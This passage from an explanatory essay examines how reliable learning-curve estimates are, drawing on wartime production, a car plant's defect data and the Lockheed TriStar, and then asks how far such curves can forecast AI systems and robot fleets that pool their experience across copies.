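| Labour hours, 152 series | 0.253 | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.098 | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches | 0.189 | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

The figures come from the 2020 working paper. The 2022 article by Lafond and colleagues keeps the main conclusion, that outside progress and experience mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Its appendix, *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021), gives the same labour exponent (0.217) and the same share (one third).

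In an average month of the labour data, cumulative output grew by about 20% and hours per unit fell by 6.6%. With an exponent of 0.217, experience accounts for about 4.4 points of that fall, leaving 2.2 points, or a third, for the time trend. These shares depend on how fast output was growing, which was extraordinarily fast in wartime. In the unit-cost data, cumulative output grew by about 7% a month. If it had grown by 10% a year, as it might in a healthy peacetime industry, experience would account for only about a tenth of the fall in cost, with the same exponent and time trend. The "half of the decline" figure therefore reflects wartime growth, and the exponents are a better guide to the effect of extra production elsewhere.

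Monthly output made almost no difference in any of the three sets once the regression included experience and time. This is evidence against economies of scale being a major confound in wartime production generally, though they seem to have mattered at Boeing.

### How firm is the split between experience and time?

The labour estimates are the firmest of the three. Lafond and colleagues estimated a separate exponent for each of the 118 series with at least ten observations, first without a time trend and then with one. The exponents varied a lot between products, but adding the trend changed most of them little. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.37, compared with 0.009 in Nordhaus's test on 34 industries. But it falls to 0.16 if the regressions allow for experience from before the war, so even here it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to experience and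 how much to the trend.

The labour exponent also depends on the estimation method. When Lafond and colleagues compared levels instead of monthly changes, the exponent was 0.304 and the trend was small and not statistically significant. On those estimates, experience would account for nearly all of the fall in cost. They prefer monthly changes because each month's cost in these data strongly resembles the previous month's, which makes regressions on levels unreliable.

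A further check in the online appendix, by contrast, reduces the estimated role of experience. It replaces cumulative output up to the current month with cumulative output up to the previous month, which halves the exponent to 0.109 and raises the trend's share to about 55%. This change matters because an unusually productive month both raises that month's cumulative total and lowers its hours per unit. Using the previous month's total as an instrument, another way to deal with this overlap, left the exponent at 0.219. Experience clearly mattered in these plants, but its share of the decline could be somewhat less than half or a great deal more.

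The contract prices are much weaker evidence. With the time trend included, the exponent of 0.106 is not statistically significant. That regression assumes that outside progress was equally fast in every branch. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own trend, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, but the standard error of 0.083 is too large to rule out a true exponent of 0.106. They had also left out the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other everyday goods, because its prices rose over the period. Those goods had a long history before the war, but excluding the only branch with a rising curve makes War Department purchases look more alike than they were.

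The unit costs cover the widest range of products, and buyers care most about total cost. Adding an index of commodity prices to the regression hardly changes the exponent, which goes from 0.055 to 0.061. But the time trend goes from a fall of 0.4% a month to a slight rise, and the price index gets an implausibly large coefficient with the wrong sign, implying that higher commodity prices made weapons cheaper. The index rose fairly steadily during the war, so it was probably too similar to a time trend for the regression to separate the two. The experience estimate is more robust to this test than the 60% share.

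It is also unclear what the trend measures. A fall of 2.2% a month adds up to about 23% fewer hours each year, far more than any normal rate of technical progress. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* found that productivity in manufacturing as a whole was falling. Mishina considered wartime programmes too short for general technological progress to affect them. The trend in the labour data more likely reflects changes that reached many war plants in the same months, such as new machinery and production-line methods. Some of these changes may have come from knowledge that one plant gained and others copied, which is still learning, though not from a plant's own output.

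Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for capital or research. New equipment saves labour, so the labour exponent probably includes some of its effect, as in the early shipyard studies. Capital deepening may also help explain why labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs, although the labour data also contain many more aircraft than the cost data, and aircraft improved unusually quickly. Research spending grew rapidly during the war, which would tend to raise the estimated effects of both experience and the trend. But much military research made weapons better instead of cheaper, so the direction of that bias is less certain than usual.

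Experience accounts for a smaller share if plants forgot some of what they had learned. The labour data fit best when plants lose 9% of their experience a month, and assuming that rate raises the trend's share from 33% to 46%. The choice between this month's and last month's cumulative output changes the estimate more than allowing for forgetting does.

### Which plants got the orders?

The labour data mostly describe single plants, and officials favoured plants that delivered quickly, so reverse causality may persist there. Ilzetzki tested for it by comparing plants' productivity before and after they gained experience. Plants that had built more aircraft had already been more productive than others for the previous twelve months. Their lead did not grow afterwards and may have shrunk. If experience had produced the lead, we would expect the lead to appear after the experience.

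His own estimates avoid this problem by using changes in demand that came from military strategy. In August 1943, for example, the Air Forces sent 376 bombers to Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts, and lost 60. Commanders became convinced that bombers needed escorts all the way, which helped keep orders for fighters high.

Ilzetzki also had better measures than most earlier researchers. Plants reported the hours that went into the last airplane they delivered each month, the floor space they used and how many shifts they ran. These records also rule out the explanation that plants ran their existing equipment for longer. Capacity use at the typical plant peaked at 52% at the end of 1942 and then fell, just as productivity was rising fastest.

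The productivity gains that Ilzetzki found are strong evidence that orders can make plants more efficient, although they don't separate experience from economies of scale. Also, when other fighter plants expand, a plant may learn from their new methods as well as gain from its own extra orders, and the regression would attribute the whole improvement to the orders.

### Defects at a car plant

Wartime studies cover many products but have little detail about what happened inside each factory. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) covers one car assembly plant for one year, with records of several hundred operations on each of about 190,000 cars. The carmaker had just redesigned the car and reorganised the workers into teams, so there was a lot to learn. It had installed the plant's new equipment before production started and changed little of it afterwards,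 which rules out capital deepening as an explanation.

They measured defects instead of cost because managers changed the speed of the line with demand and around holidays, and line speed largely determined unit cost. The average car had about 70 defects in mid-August, 20 eight weeks later and 10 by the end of the production year. Each tenfold increase in cumulative output roughly halved defects per car, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.30 and a learning rate of 19%.

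Adding a time trend usually weakens the estimated effect of experience, but here it strengthened it. The exponent rose from 0.284 to 0.329 in weekly data and from 0.301 to 0.361 in daily data, because defects rose slightly with time at any given level of experience. Experience and time therefore have opposite signs in both datasets, although Lafond and colleagues' summary reports this only for the weekly data. Forgetting could explain the rise in defects. In a model with forgetting, the plant lost an estimated 3% to 7% of its experience each week, but that model fits hardly any better than one with a simple trend.

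Workers might also have grown tired of reporting problems, which would make defects appear to fall. Independently of these reports, quality inspectors examined 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day. Their scores, which gave more weight to serious faults, also fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest.

Reverse causality is harder to exclude. A manager launching a new car has good reason to run the line slowly while engineers fix problems and to speed it up afterward. Cumulative output would then rise quickly as defects fell, even if making more cars did not cause the improvement. Levitt and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote. They also used each shift's cumulative output as an instrument for the other's and got similar exponents. This addresses managers moving work to the better shift, but not a decision to speed up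 both. Since cumulative output grew a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, this early period strongly influences the exponent.

The study's strength is that it shows the second shift inherited nearly all of what the first had learned. The second shift started seven weeks later but did at least as well from the outset and averaged 5–10% fewer defects. Because of this inherited knowledge, the shift would seem to have learned nothing if a researcher had data only for that shift and related its defects to its own cumulative output. The daily figures would give an exponent of 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

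Other evidence also suggests that the improvements were mostly in the plant and its procedures. The same stations on the line tended to have the most defects on both shifts, although different people worked there. Keeping absences at the level of the plant's better days would have reduced defects by only about 1%. In the published article, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) conclude that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. Managers visited each team about every two weeks to deal with the problems on its whiteboard. A plant with the same output but no such visits might have had a much flatter learning curve.

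Knowledge passed less easily from one version of the car to another. When the plant introduced a second version and later a third, each started with far more defects than the cars already in production. The third was a specialised form of the first, and its launch raised defects on the first by almost 30%, perhaps because the same people had to solve the problems of both.

A falling defect rate is also worth less than it might seem. Levitt and colleagues found that each extra defect went with about 48 cents more in warranty payments, so 60 fewer defects saved the company roughly $29 a car. That estimate covers claims from at most the first year after a car was built and leaves out what customers would pay for a better car, so the true gain was larger. Even so, a fall of more than 80% in defects does not mean the cars became much cheaper to produce.

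### An airliner that became harder to build

The wartime and car plant data mostly cover periods of rapid improvement. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Lanier Benkard studied the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner whose labour requirements fell and then rose. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the direct labour hours for each one. The 112th, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose to a second peak with the 181st airplane in March 1980.

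A simple learning curve works well up to the 112th airplane. The drop in hours from the first airplane to the 112th implies an exponent of 0.38 and a learning rate of 23%. Extending the curve predicts about 188,000 hours for the 181st airplane. It actually took more than 226,000, because no later airplane took as few hours as the 112th.

Benkard found that the obvious explanations for the rise in hours per airplane don't fit. A machinists' strike at Lockheed in late 1977 coincided only with the very beginning of the rise, and the second peak came more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll when orders were scarce, hours per airplane would have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. Economies of scale don't explain the rise either, because higher output went with fewer hours per airplane only in the first half of the programme,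 and with more in the second.

A model that includes forgetting fits the data better, partly because output was erratic. Lockheed finished as many as 42 TriStars in one year and as few as 4 in another. When it laid people off it lost their experience, and it often couldn't hire the same people back when orders recovered. Union rules made this worse because workers with seniority could claim a better job when it opened and others then moved into the jobs they had left, so a single vacancy could put as many as ten people into new positions.

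Forgetting can raise hours per airplane even while cumulative output keeps growing. Suppose a firm forgets 5% of its experience each month, and its hours per airplane are proportional to experience raised to the power −0.4. If it builds 3 airplanes a month for long enough, its experience settles at 60 airplanes. If orders then drop to one every two months, its experience declines towards 10. After a year it has fallen to about 37, and each airplane takes 21% more hours than before orders dropped, whereas a curve based on cumulative output would predict fewer hours.

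The TriStar's design also changed. From 1978 Lockheed built a version with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout. This version accounted for a fifth of all TriStars. Its introduction overlapped with the rise in hours, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a new design for forgetting, or the reverse. Benkard could compare versions that Lockheed built at the same time on the same line, and found evidence that experience faded and that only part of it carried over to new versions.

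This case also shows that correcting a learning curve can raise the estimated learning rate. Benkard points out that if production is smooth, a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting can look the same as a rate of 25% with 5% forgetting. In the second case, a firm learns more from an extra airplane than the simple curve suggests, but the benefit wears off. A large order followed by a gap would lower a firm's costs much less in the long run than the same number of airplanes spread over several years.

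Experience has also transferred incompletely between versions of products other than the TriStar. Lafond and colleagues report that Irwin and Klenow found experience in making memory chips carrying over to the next generation in only two of seven cases, although it spread readily between firms, even across borders. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, estimated a learning rate of about 9% for the F-35A, compared with about 14% for two other recent American fighters, and attributes the lower rate to the strategy of building several versions from one basic airframe. The evidence from the TriStar and the car plant makes this explanation plausible, but Bongers fitted ordinary learning curves to purchase costs, and the three fighters differ in many other ways.

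### Simple and corrected estimates

The table below compares simple learning curves with estimates that allow for at least one confound. Each percentage is the change per doubling of cumulative output. The last column gives the corrected exponent as a share of the simple one.

| Case | What changes | Simple estimate | Corrected estimate | What the correction allows for | Exponent remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
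| Liberty ships (Thompson) | Output from the same labour and equipment | 41% more | 22% more | Equipment | 59% |
| B-17 bombers (Mishina) | Labour hours per airframe | 28% fewer | 18% fewer | Monthly output and equipment | 62% |
| Wartime aircraft, ships and vehicles (Lafond and colleagues) | Labour hours per unit | 16% fewer | 14% fewer | Time trend | 86% |
| 523 wartime products (Lafond and colleagues) | Unit cost | 7% lower | 4% lower | Time trend | 56% |
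| War Department contracts (Lafond and colleagues) | Price | 12% lower | 7% lower, not significant | Time trend | 56% |
| Car plant, daily data (Levitt and colleagues) | Defects per car | 19% fewer | 22% fewer | Time trend | 120% |
| Rocket launches (Terzi and Nicoli) | Launch cost per kilogram | 21% lower | 6% lower | Year and family of rockets | About 26% |

The TriStar is missing because no single simple curve describes it, and Ilzetzki's estimate is missing because it measures the response to new orders rather than to cumulative output.

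The percentages in different rows have different units, so they shouldn't be ranked or averaged. The shipyards' 22% gain in output, for instance, corresponds to an 18% fall in labour hours per ship. If labour makes up 30% of a product's cost, a 14% fall in labour hours lowers that cost by about 4%. Converting a 22% fall in defects into a fall in cost requires knowing what each defect costs to fix.

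The last column avoids the problem of units, but the corrections differ. A time trend removes only steady improvement, so the 86% for wartime labour hours might well have been lower if Lafond and colleagues had been able to include equipment, as Thompson and Mishina did. Mishina's figure drops from 62% to 11% if the regression also includes the plant's record monthly output. None of the corrections in the table includes a direct measure of research.

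## How far can learning curves be used to forecast AI that pools its experience?

People learn most jobs by doing them, but each person has to learn separately, and an employer loses much of what they know when they leave. Copies of an AI system could avoid both problems if whatever each copy learned went into a shared model. The language models of 2025 lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving from their own work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that his human video editors got better by noticing small things over months, while a model lost what it had learned about his preferences at the end of each session. He argued that once developers solve this, copies doing different jobs will combine what they learn, so one AI will in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might soon become superintelligent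 even if nobody improved its algorithms further. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as well as a human does.

Using learning curves to forecast AI that pools its experience is attractive because such AI could accumulate experience much faster than firms or industries do. A consulting firm with 1,000 staff accumulates 10,000 consultant-years of experience in a decade. A million copies of an AI working at a consultant's pace would match that in under four days. An industry whose cumulative output grows by 10% a year needs about 72 years to increase it a thousandfold, whereas an AI company could do so by starting more copies.

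Six months later Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was more cautious about the gains. He expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth will see much that the others missed. He wouldn't be surprised if improvement followed a power law in the number of copies. That would be a learning curve with copies counted instead of airplanes. The forecast depends heavily on the exponent, but Patel doesn't suggest one.

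### What the exponent does to the forecast

This table shows how many times lower cost would be after a large increase in experience, if nothing else changed:

| Exponent (b) | Learning rate | 1,000 times the experience | 1,000,000 times the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 20% | 9.1 | 83 |
| 0.16 | 10% | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Halving the exponent reduces the predicted gain to its square root. Over a single doubling of output, a forecaster who uses 0.32 when the truth is 0.16 expects cost to fall by 20% instead of 10%. Over ten doublings, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase, the same mistake makes the predicted gain three times too large. The corrected wartime exponents of 0.217 for labour hours and 0.055 for unit cost would give gains of 4.5 and 1.5 times over the same range.

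The increase in experience is also easy to overstate. A thousand copies gain a thousand times as much experience as one copy, but they add it to what the model already learned in training. Suppose that its training on human writing is worth 500 years of experience at some job. A thousand copies working for a year would bring the total to 1,500 years, only three times as much, and with an exponent of 0.32 cost would fall by 30%. Lafond and colleagues faced the same problem when they had to guess how much experience aircraft makers had before the war.

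Spreading copies across many jobs dilutes their experience too. If a million copies are split evenly among 1,000 occupations and nothing learned in one helps in another, each occupation gets the experience of only 1,000 copies. Patel's idea of one AI learning every job therefore depends on much of what it learns in one job helping in others. At Lockheed and the car plant, even experience with one version of a product carried over only partly to another.

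*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares planning the training of a language model to using Wright's curve, with pieces of text in place of aircraft. It connects power laws to work with a "heavy tail" of rare situations. Suppose a system fails the first time it meets any situation and handles it correctly ever after. If a job consists of 100 equally common situations, with no heavy tail, the failure rate falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. It drops to 37% after 100 tasks and to almost zero after 1,000.

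Now suppose there are infinitely many situations, and that the frequency of the rth most common one is proportional to 1/r^a, with a greater than 1. The failure rate then falls roughly as a power law with an exponent of 1 − 1/a. If a is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and a thousandfold increase in experience cuts failures by a factor of 32. If a is 1.25, so that rare situations make up much more of the job, the exponent is 0.2 and the factor is only 4. In such a job the millionth copy would still meet new situations, but each would be so rare that learning it would hardly lower the overall failure rate.

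### Why a good trend forecast can fail here

Suppose that the cumulative use of an AI service has doubled every year while its cost per task has fallen by 20% a year. The fitted exponent is 0.32. The fall might have come entirely from experience, entirely from outside progress such as better chips, or from both equally. Here is what each possibility implies for the following year:

| Cause of the past decline | Cost if use doubles as usual | Cost if experience grows 1,000-fold |
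|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 20% lower | About 9 times lower |
| Half experience, half outside progress | 20% lower | About 3.4 times lower |
| Outside progress only | 20% lower | 20% lower |

In a normal year all three rows give the same answer, much as the experience and time models did for past technologies, so the historical data cannot show which is right.

Pooling would let experience grow faster than the other causes of improvement. Chips, research and training methods would not improve a thousandfold just because a company started more copies, so the forecast has to use only the part of the learning curve's slope that experience causes.

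### The confounds in AI data

Each of the main confounds in manufacturing has a plausible counterpart in AI:

| In manufacturing | In AI | What a simple curve would do |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | More computing power for training, or for each answer | Credit the extra power to experience |
| Time trend | Better base models and algorithms | Credit progress made before release to use after release |
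| Research | Paid experts who write practice problems | Credit deliberate spending to practice |
| Input prices and margins | Cheaper chips, or price cuts to win customers | Mistake a lower price for a more capable system |
| Reverse causality | Better systems attract more users | Treat growth in use as the cause of the improvement |
| Survivor selection | Companies withdraw products that disappoint | Leave out systems that were used and didn't improve |

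The time trend is likely to be the largest of these. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast AI improves for a given amount of computing power. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + q

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, k is the effect of increasing it, and q is the quality of the algorithms. Compute and q have risen together, so they are collinear, much as experience and time are in factories. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three families of Llama models. Within each family, the models differed in size but shared a training recipe, so differences in capability came from compute.

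On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would have improved them by about 0.30, which is equivalent to cutting the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. Estimates of that yearly reduction ranged from none to fiftyfold, mainly because the three families gave different values of k. Compute is much easier to count than useful experience, so a similar estimate of the effect of deployment would probably be even less certain.

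The equation has no term for deployment, so if companies trained new models on what earlier ones had learned from users, the benefit would be part of q. The 0.30 units may therefore include progress that came from use. They are closer to a ceiling on what data from users could have added directly, because new training methods account for some of them.

Evidence from pretraining, the first stage of training, is easier to interpret. In this stage a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the trend in loss for models from Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, and was published a month after OpenAI released its own trend. Loss fell over time at both companies. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding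 successful attempts, so a new model can have a lower loss than its predecessor before any customer has used it.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in AI capability came from better algorithms, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms. Many AI copies would then produce rapid improvement, but through research, like the process research on specialty chemicals. A curve drawn against the number of copies at work would combine the effects of research and pooled experience.

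Pretraining doesn't account for all gains in capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download, holding constant their perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. Capability at a given perplexity still rose about half as fast as that of the best such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. The half that remains after accounting for pretraining would include any learning from deployment, but also any gains from reinforcement learning on purpose-built problems and from letting a model spend more computation on each answer.

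The trend also changes speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best models' capabilities have improved 90% faster since April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If use of AI also started growing faster that year, a regression with a steady time trend would attribute the extra progress to experience, because the trend couldn't account for the acceleration.

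The causes also interact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help more when training runs are larger. In his made-up example, a method saves a tenth of the effort in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Deployment data could behave in the same way if a stronger base model learned more from each failure. The exponent would then depend on the base model.

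The practice problems that companies buy to train AI are a further difficulty. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that companies pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers. Companies would have reason to spend the most on jobs where they expect the most customers. AI would then improve fastest in the jobs where it is used most, even if it learned nothing from its users.

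### Experience curves already applied to AI and robots

Some forecasters already apply experience curves to robots, usually using price data. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* reports that one leading manufacturer's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, and attributes such declines to the same curves as those for solar panels and batteries. If the manufacturer's cumulative output grew tenfold over those two years, the learning rate would be 31%. But an average price also falls when a company adds a smaller model or accepts a thinner margin.

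Falling parts prices are another reason for caution. The consultancy Bain expects two components that make up about 40% of a humanoid robot's production cost to become 70–80% cheaper as more companies make them, according to Yicai Global's *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*. That alone would cut the robot's cost by about 30%, even if the firms assembling it learned nothing. A cheaper robot is also not necessarily more skilful, so none of these figures is much evidence about pooled experience.

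*Augment Engineering* (2026) fits Wright's law to the time needed for 82 pieces of work made with AI tools. The exponent is 0.44, a learning rate of 26%, which would make work about 21 times as fast after a thousandfold increase in cumulative output. The data don't support extrapolating that far, because almost all of the gain came in one step. The median piece took 30 hours while the tools were new, 9 hours in the next phase and 10 in the last. The fit also does not adjust for the complexity of each piece, and the later ones may have been harder. The people using the tools were learning too, so even a smooth curve would not show how much the AI had learned.

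### Experiments with robot fleets

A better estimate comes from giving the same starting model different amounts of experience. *SOP* (2026) did this with fleets of one, two and four robots restocking grocery shelves. Each fleet had three hours to improve its copy of a pretrained model. The robots sent their experience to a central computer, which kept sending back updated versions of the model.

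| Robots | Failure rate after three hours | Minutes to reach 80% success | Total robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 174 | 174 |
| 2 | 11.3% | 127 | 253 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 72 | 287 |

As the fleet grew from one robot to four, failures fell by 38% with each doubling, an exponent of 0.69. That is much steeper than the usual industrial curve, and neither a better base model nor the passage of time can explain it. The experiment also used the same number of processors for each fleet. However, people stepped in when a robot was about to fail, and the system learned from their corrections. A larger fleet probably received more corrections, so the exponent combines the robots' experience with human teaching.

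The same study gives Patel's argument some of its best support. For a model with half the usual pretraining data, 80 more hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate only from 58% to 61%, while three hours of practice and correction on the job raised it from 57% to 80%. A robot seems to learn far more from its own mistakes than from extra examples of people doing the task well. But models with more pretraining started and finished at a higher level, so experience did not make up for less pretraining.

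*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used fleets of up to 96 robots and removed most of the teaching. People only reset the workspace and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. For each task, fleets of different sizes started with the same control model and spent the same time per robot collecting experience. The study then tested the resulting models in 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no data.

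The task with the largest fleet was packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which took two to three minutes. The starting model succeeded 79.2% of the time. Training with 16 robots raised this to 86.7%, and training with 96 raised it to 98.3%. Failures fell from 16 in 120 attempts to 2, so the exponent between those fleet sizes is about 1.2. With only two failures, the true failure rate for the 96-robot fleet could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 6%, which alone puts the exponent between about 0.5 and 1.9. Even the low end is above the classic curve's 0.32.

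But the results do not follow a learning curve for small fleets. With eight robots, training made the model worse at this task and at assembling a stool. The study suggests that small fleets may not have collected a wide enough variety of successful attempts to cover the ways the model failed. Below some minimum amount of experience, this kind of learning may make performance worse, and no power law with a positive exponent allows for that.

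How the training used the experience also mattered a great deal. The full method looked for successful attempts that resembled recent failures and practised those more often. When the researchers turned this off for the fleet of 16, success dropped from 86.7% to 64.2%, well below the starting model. Success also fell from 86.7% to 80% when updates were sent out a third as often, and to 75% when they were sent out five times as often. A count of attempts leaves out much of what determined the result, as with the managers' visits at the car plant.

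These exponents describe failure rates, so they shouldn't go into the earlier table for cost. Suppose that failed and successful attempts take equally long and robot time is the only cost. Raising success from 86.7% to 98.3% with a fleet six times as large then lowers the cost per packed box by only 12%, which gives a cost exponent of 0.07. The exponent would be much higher if each failure broke a phone or required a person to step in. A buyer may even refuse a robot that fails one time in eight but accept one that fails one time in sixty.

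### Language agents and larger fleets

Comparable evidence for language models is scarcer. *Synergy* (2026) tested a software agent that accumulated experience while using one of two language models. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 63.0% to 82.6% with one model and from 60.8% to 83.0% with the other. More than 70% of the improvement came in the first five rounds, and then the curves flattened. The model stayed the same within each test, so the gain did not come from switching to a newer one. But if each round repeated the same problems, some of the gain came from remembering them, and the agent would improve less on new work.

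*Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that scaling laws for robots mostly concern either resources used before deployment, such as demonstrations, or extra computation during a single attempt. They don't describe a working robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skill. But that research also found that varied conditions are often more useful than repeated ones, so a thousand copies in identical warehouses would probably learn less than a thousand in different ones.

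There is more theory than evidence about larger fleets. A theorem in *LAWS* (2026) implies that 1,000 robots sharing a library of solutions will cover the tasks they meet about 1,000 times sooner than one robot would. The theorem assumes that the mix of tasks never changes, and the fleet ends up at the same level as the single robot. In the grocery experiment, four robots reached 80% success 2.4 times as fast as one and used 65% more robot time in total. *SOP* calls this speedup close to proportional and leaves open whether that would hold for much larger fleets.

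The grocery experiment covers two doublings of fleet size, and the phone-packing results for 8 to 96 robots cover about three and a half. Forecasting the effect of a thousandfold increase requires extrapolating these results to about ten doublings.

### Could AI learn faster than human firms?

Defenders of a steep curve can point out that rising input prices, better quality and forgetting can all hide learning, and that controlling for other factors can remove gains that experience made possible. For example, if a deployed system's repeated failures on one kind of tax return lead its developers to design a better training method, an estimate that holds algorithms fixed will exclude the resulting improvement.

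Human firms may also be a poor guide because they lose so much of what they learn. Lockheed lost experience when it laid people off, while a company can store an AI model indefinitely and copy it exactly. If poor communication and staff turnover hold down the exponents of human firms, AI could well have a higher one. The steep learning curves from the robot fleets are consistent with this. However, training a model on new tasks can still erase old skills, which *SOP* lists as an unsolved problem for fleets that keep learning.

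Treating human exponents as a lower limit would be equally wrong, because AI may need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that a collective needing 1,000 times as much data could still learn faster than a human, since tens of thousands of copies would be gathering it. That's right for a single human, but 10,000 copies that each learn a thousandth as much from an example are only equivalent to ten people who share everything perfectly, and many firms have more than ten people doing the same job.

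The comment also gives winning a war as an example of a skill that copies couldn't learn this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Any work with slow results has a milder version of this problem. If it takes two years to find out whether a business strategy succeeded, starting more copies produces more results after two years but none sooner.

Local knowledge also limits pooling. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks of this kind. Experience from 1,000 other laboratories would help an AI recognize macrophages in general, but it would help much less with this laboratory's own methods. Patel thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is like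 this. The more of this work a job involves, the more each copy of the AI has to learn for itself, as a human employee would.

A learning curve describes making the same product more cheaply or with fewer defects, but Patel predicts a superintelligence, which would do things that no earlier system could do. An exponent estimated from phone boxes or bombers can't be used to predict when that would happen. Pooled experience might produce new abilities at some threshold that the curve doesn't show, or it might only make existing abilities more reliable.

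### A test that holds the base model fixed

An AI company could estimate the causal exponent directly. It would start with one base model and randomly assign work to separate groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies for a month. Each group would pool its experience and update its own version of the model. Every version would then attempt the same new tasks, from customers whose work no group had seen. All the groups would run in the same month, so no time trend could explain a difference between them.

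Each group should also get the same amount of computation for training and the same number of human corrections, or the larger groups will benefit from more of both. One additional group should get as much extra training as the others, but on bought practice problems, to show whether experience from real work is worth more than the same amount of ordinary training. The company should repeat each group several times, since an exponent can depend on a handful of failures, and publish all the runs, including those that got worse.

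The outcome should include the full cost of each completed task, including computing power and the human time spent checking and repairing failures. Otherwise a system that improves by spending ten times as long on each answer will look as if it has learned. Moving each group's experience to the next base model would also be a useful test. If most of the benefit disappears, companies will have to gather experience again with each new model, and the gains from a large deployment will be as temporary as those from a burst of orders at Lockheed.

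A company with a large service could run a cheaper version of the experiment on data it already has. It could train one copy of the base model on everything the service recorded and others on random samples, down to a thousandth of the total. That would cover ten doublings without deploying any more copies. But a small fleet in real use would gather different experience from that in a small sample of a large fleet's records. In both robot experiments, improved versions went back to work and produced the next round of data. The sampled records would all come from the large fleet's models, some of them already improved. Models trained on small samples might therefore perform better than a small fleet really would, and the estimated exponent might be too low.
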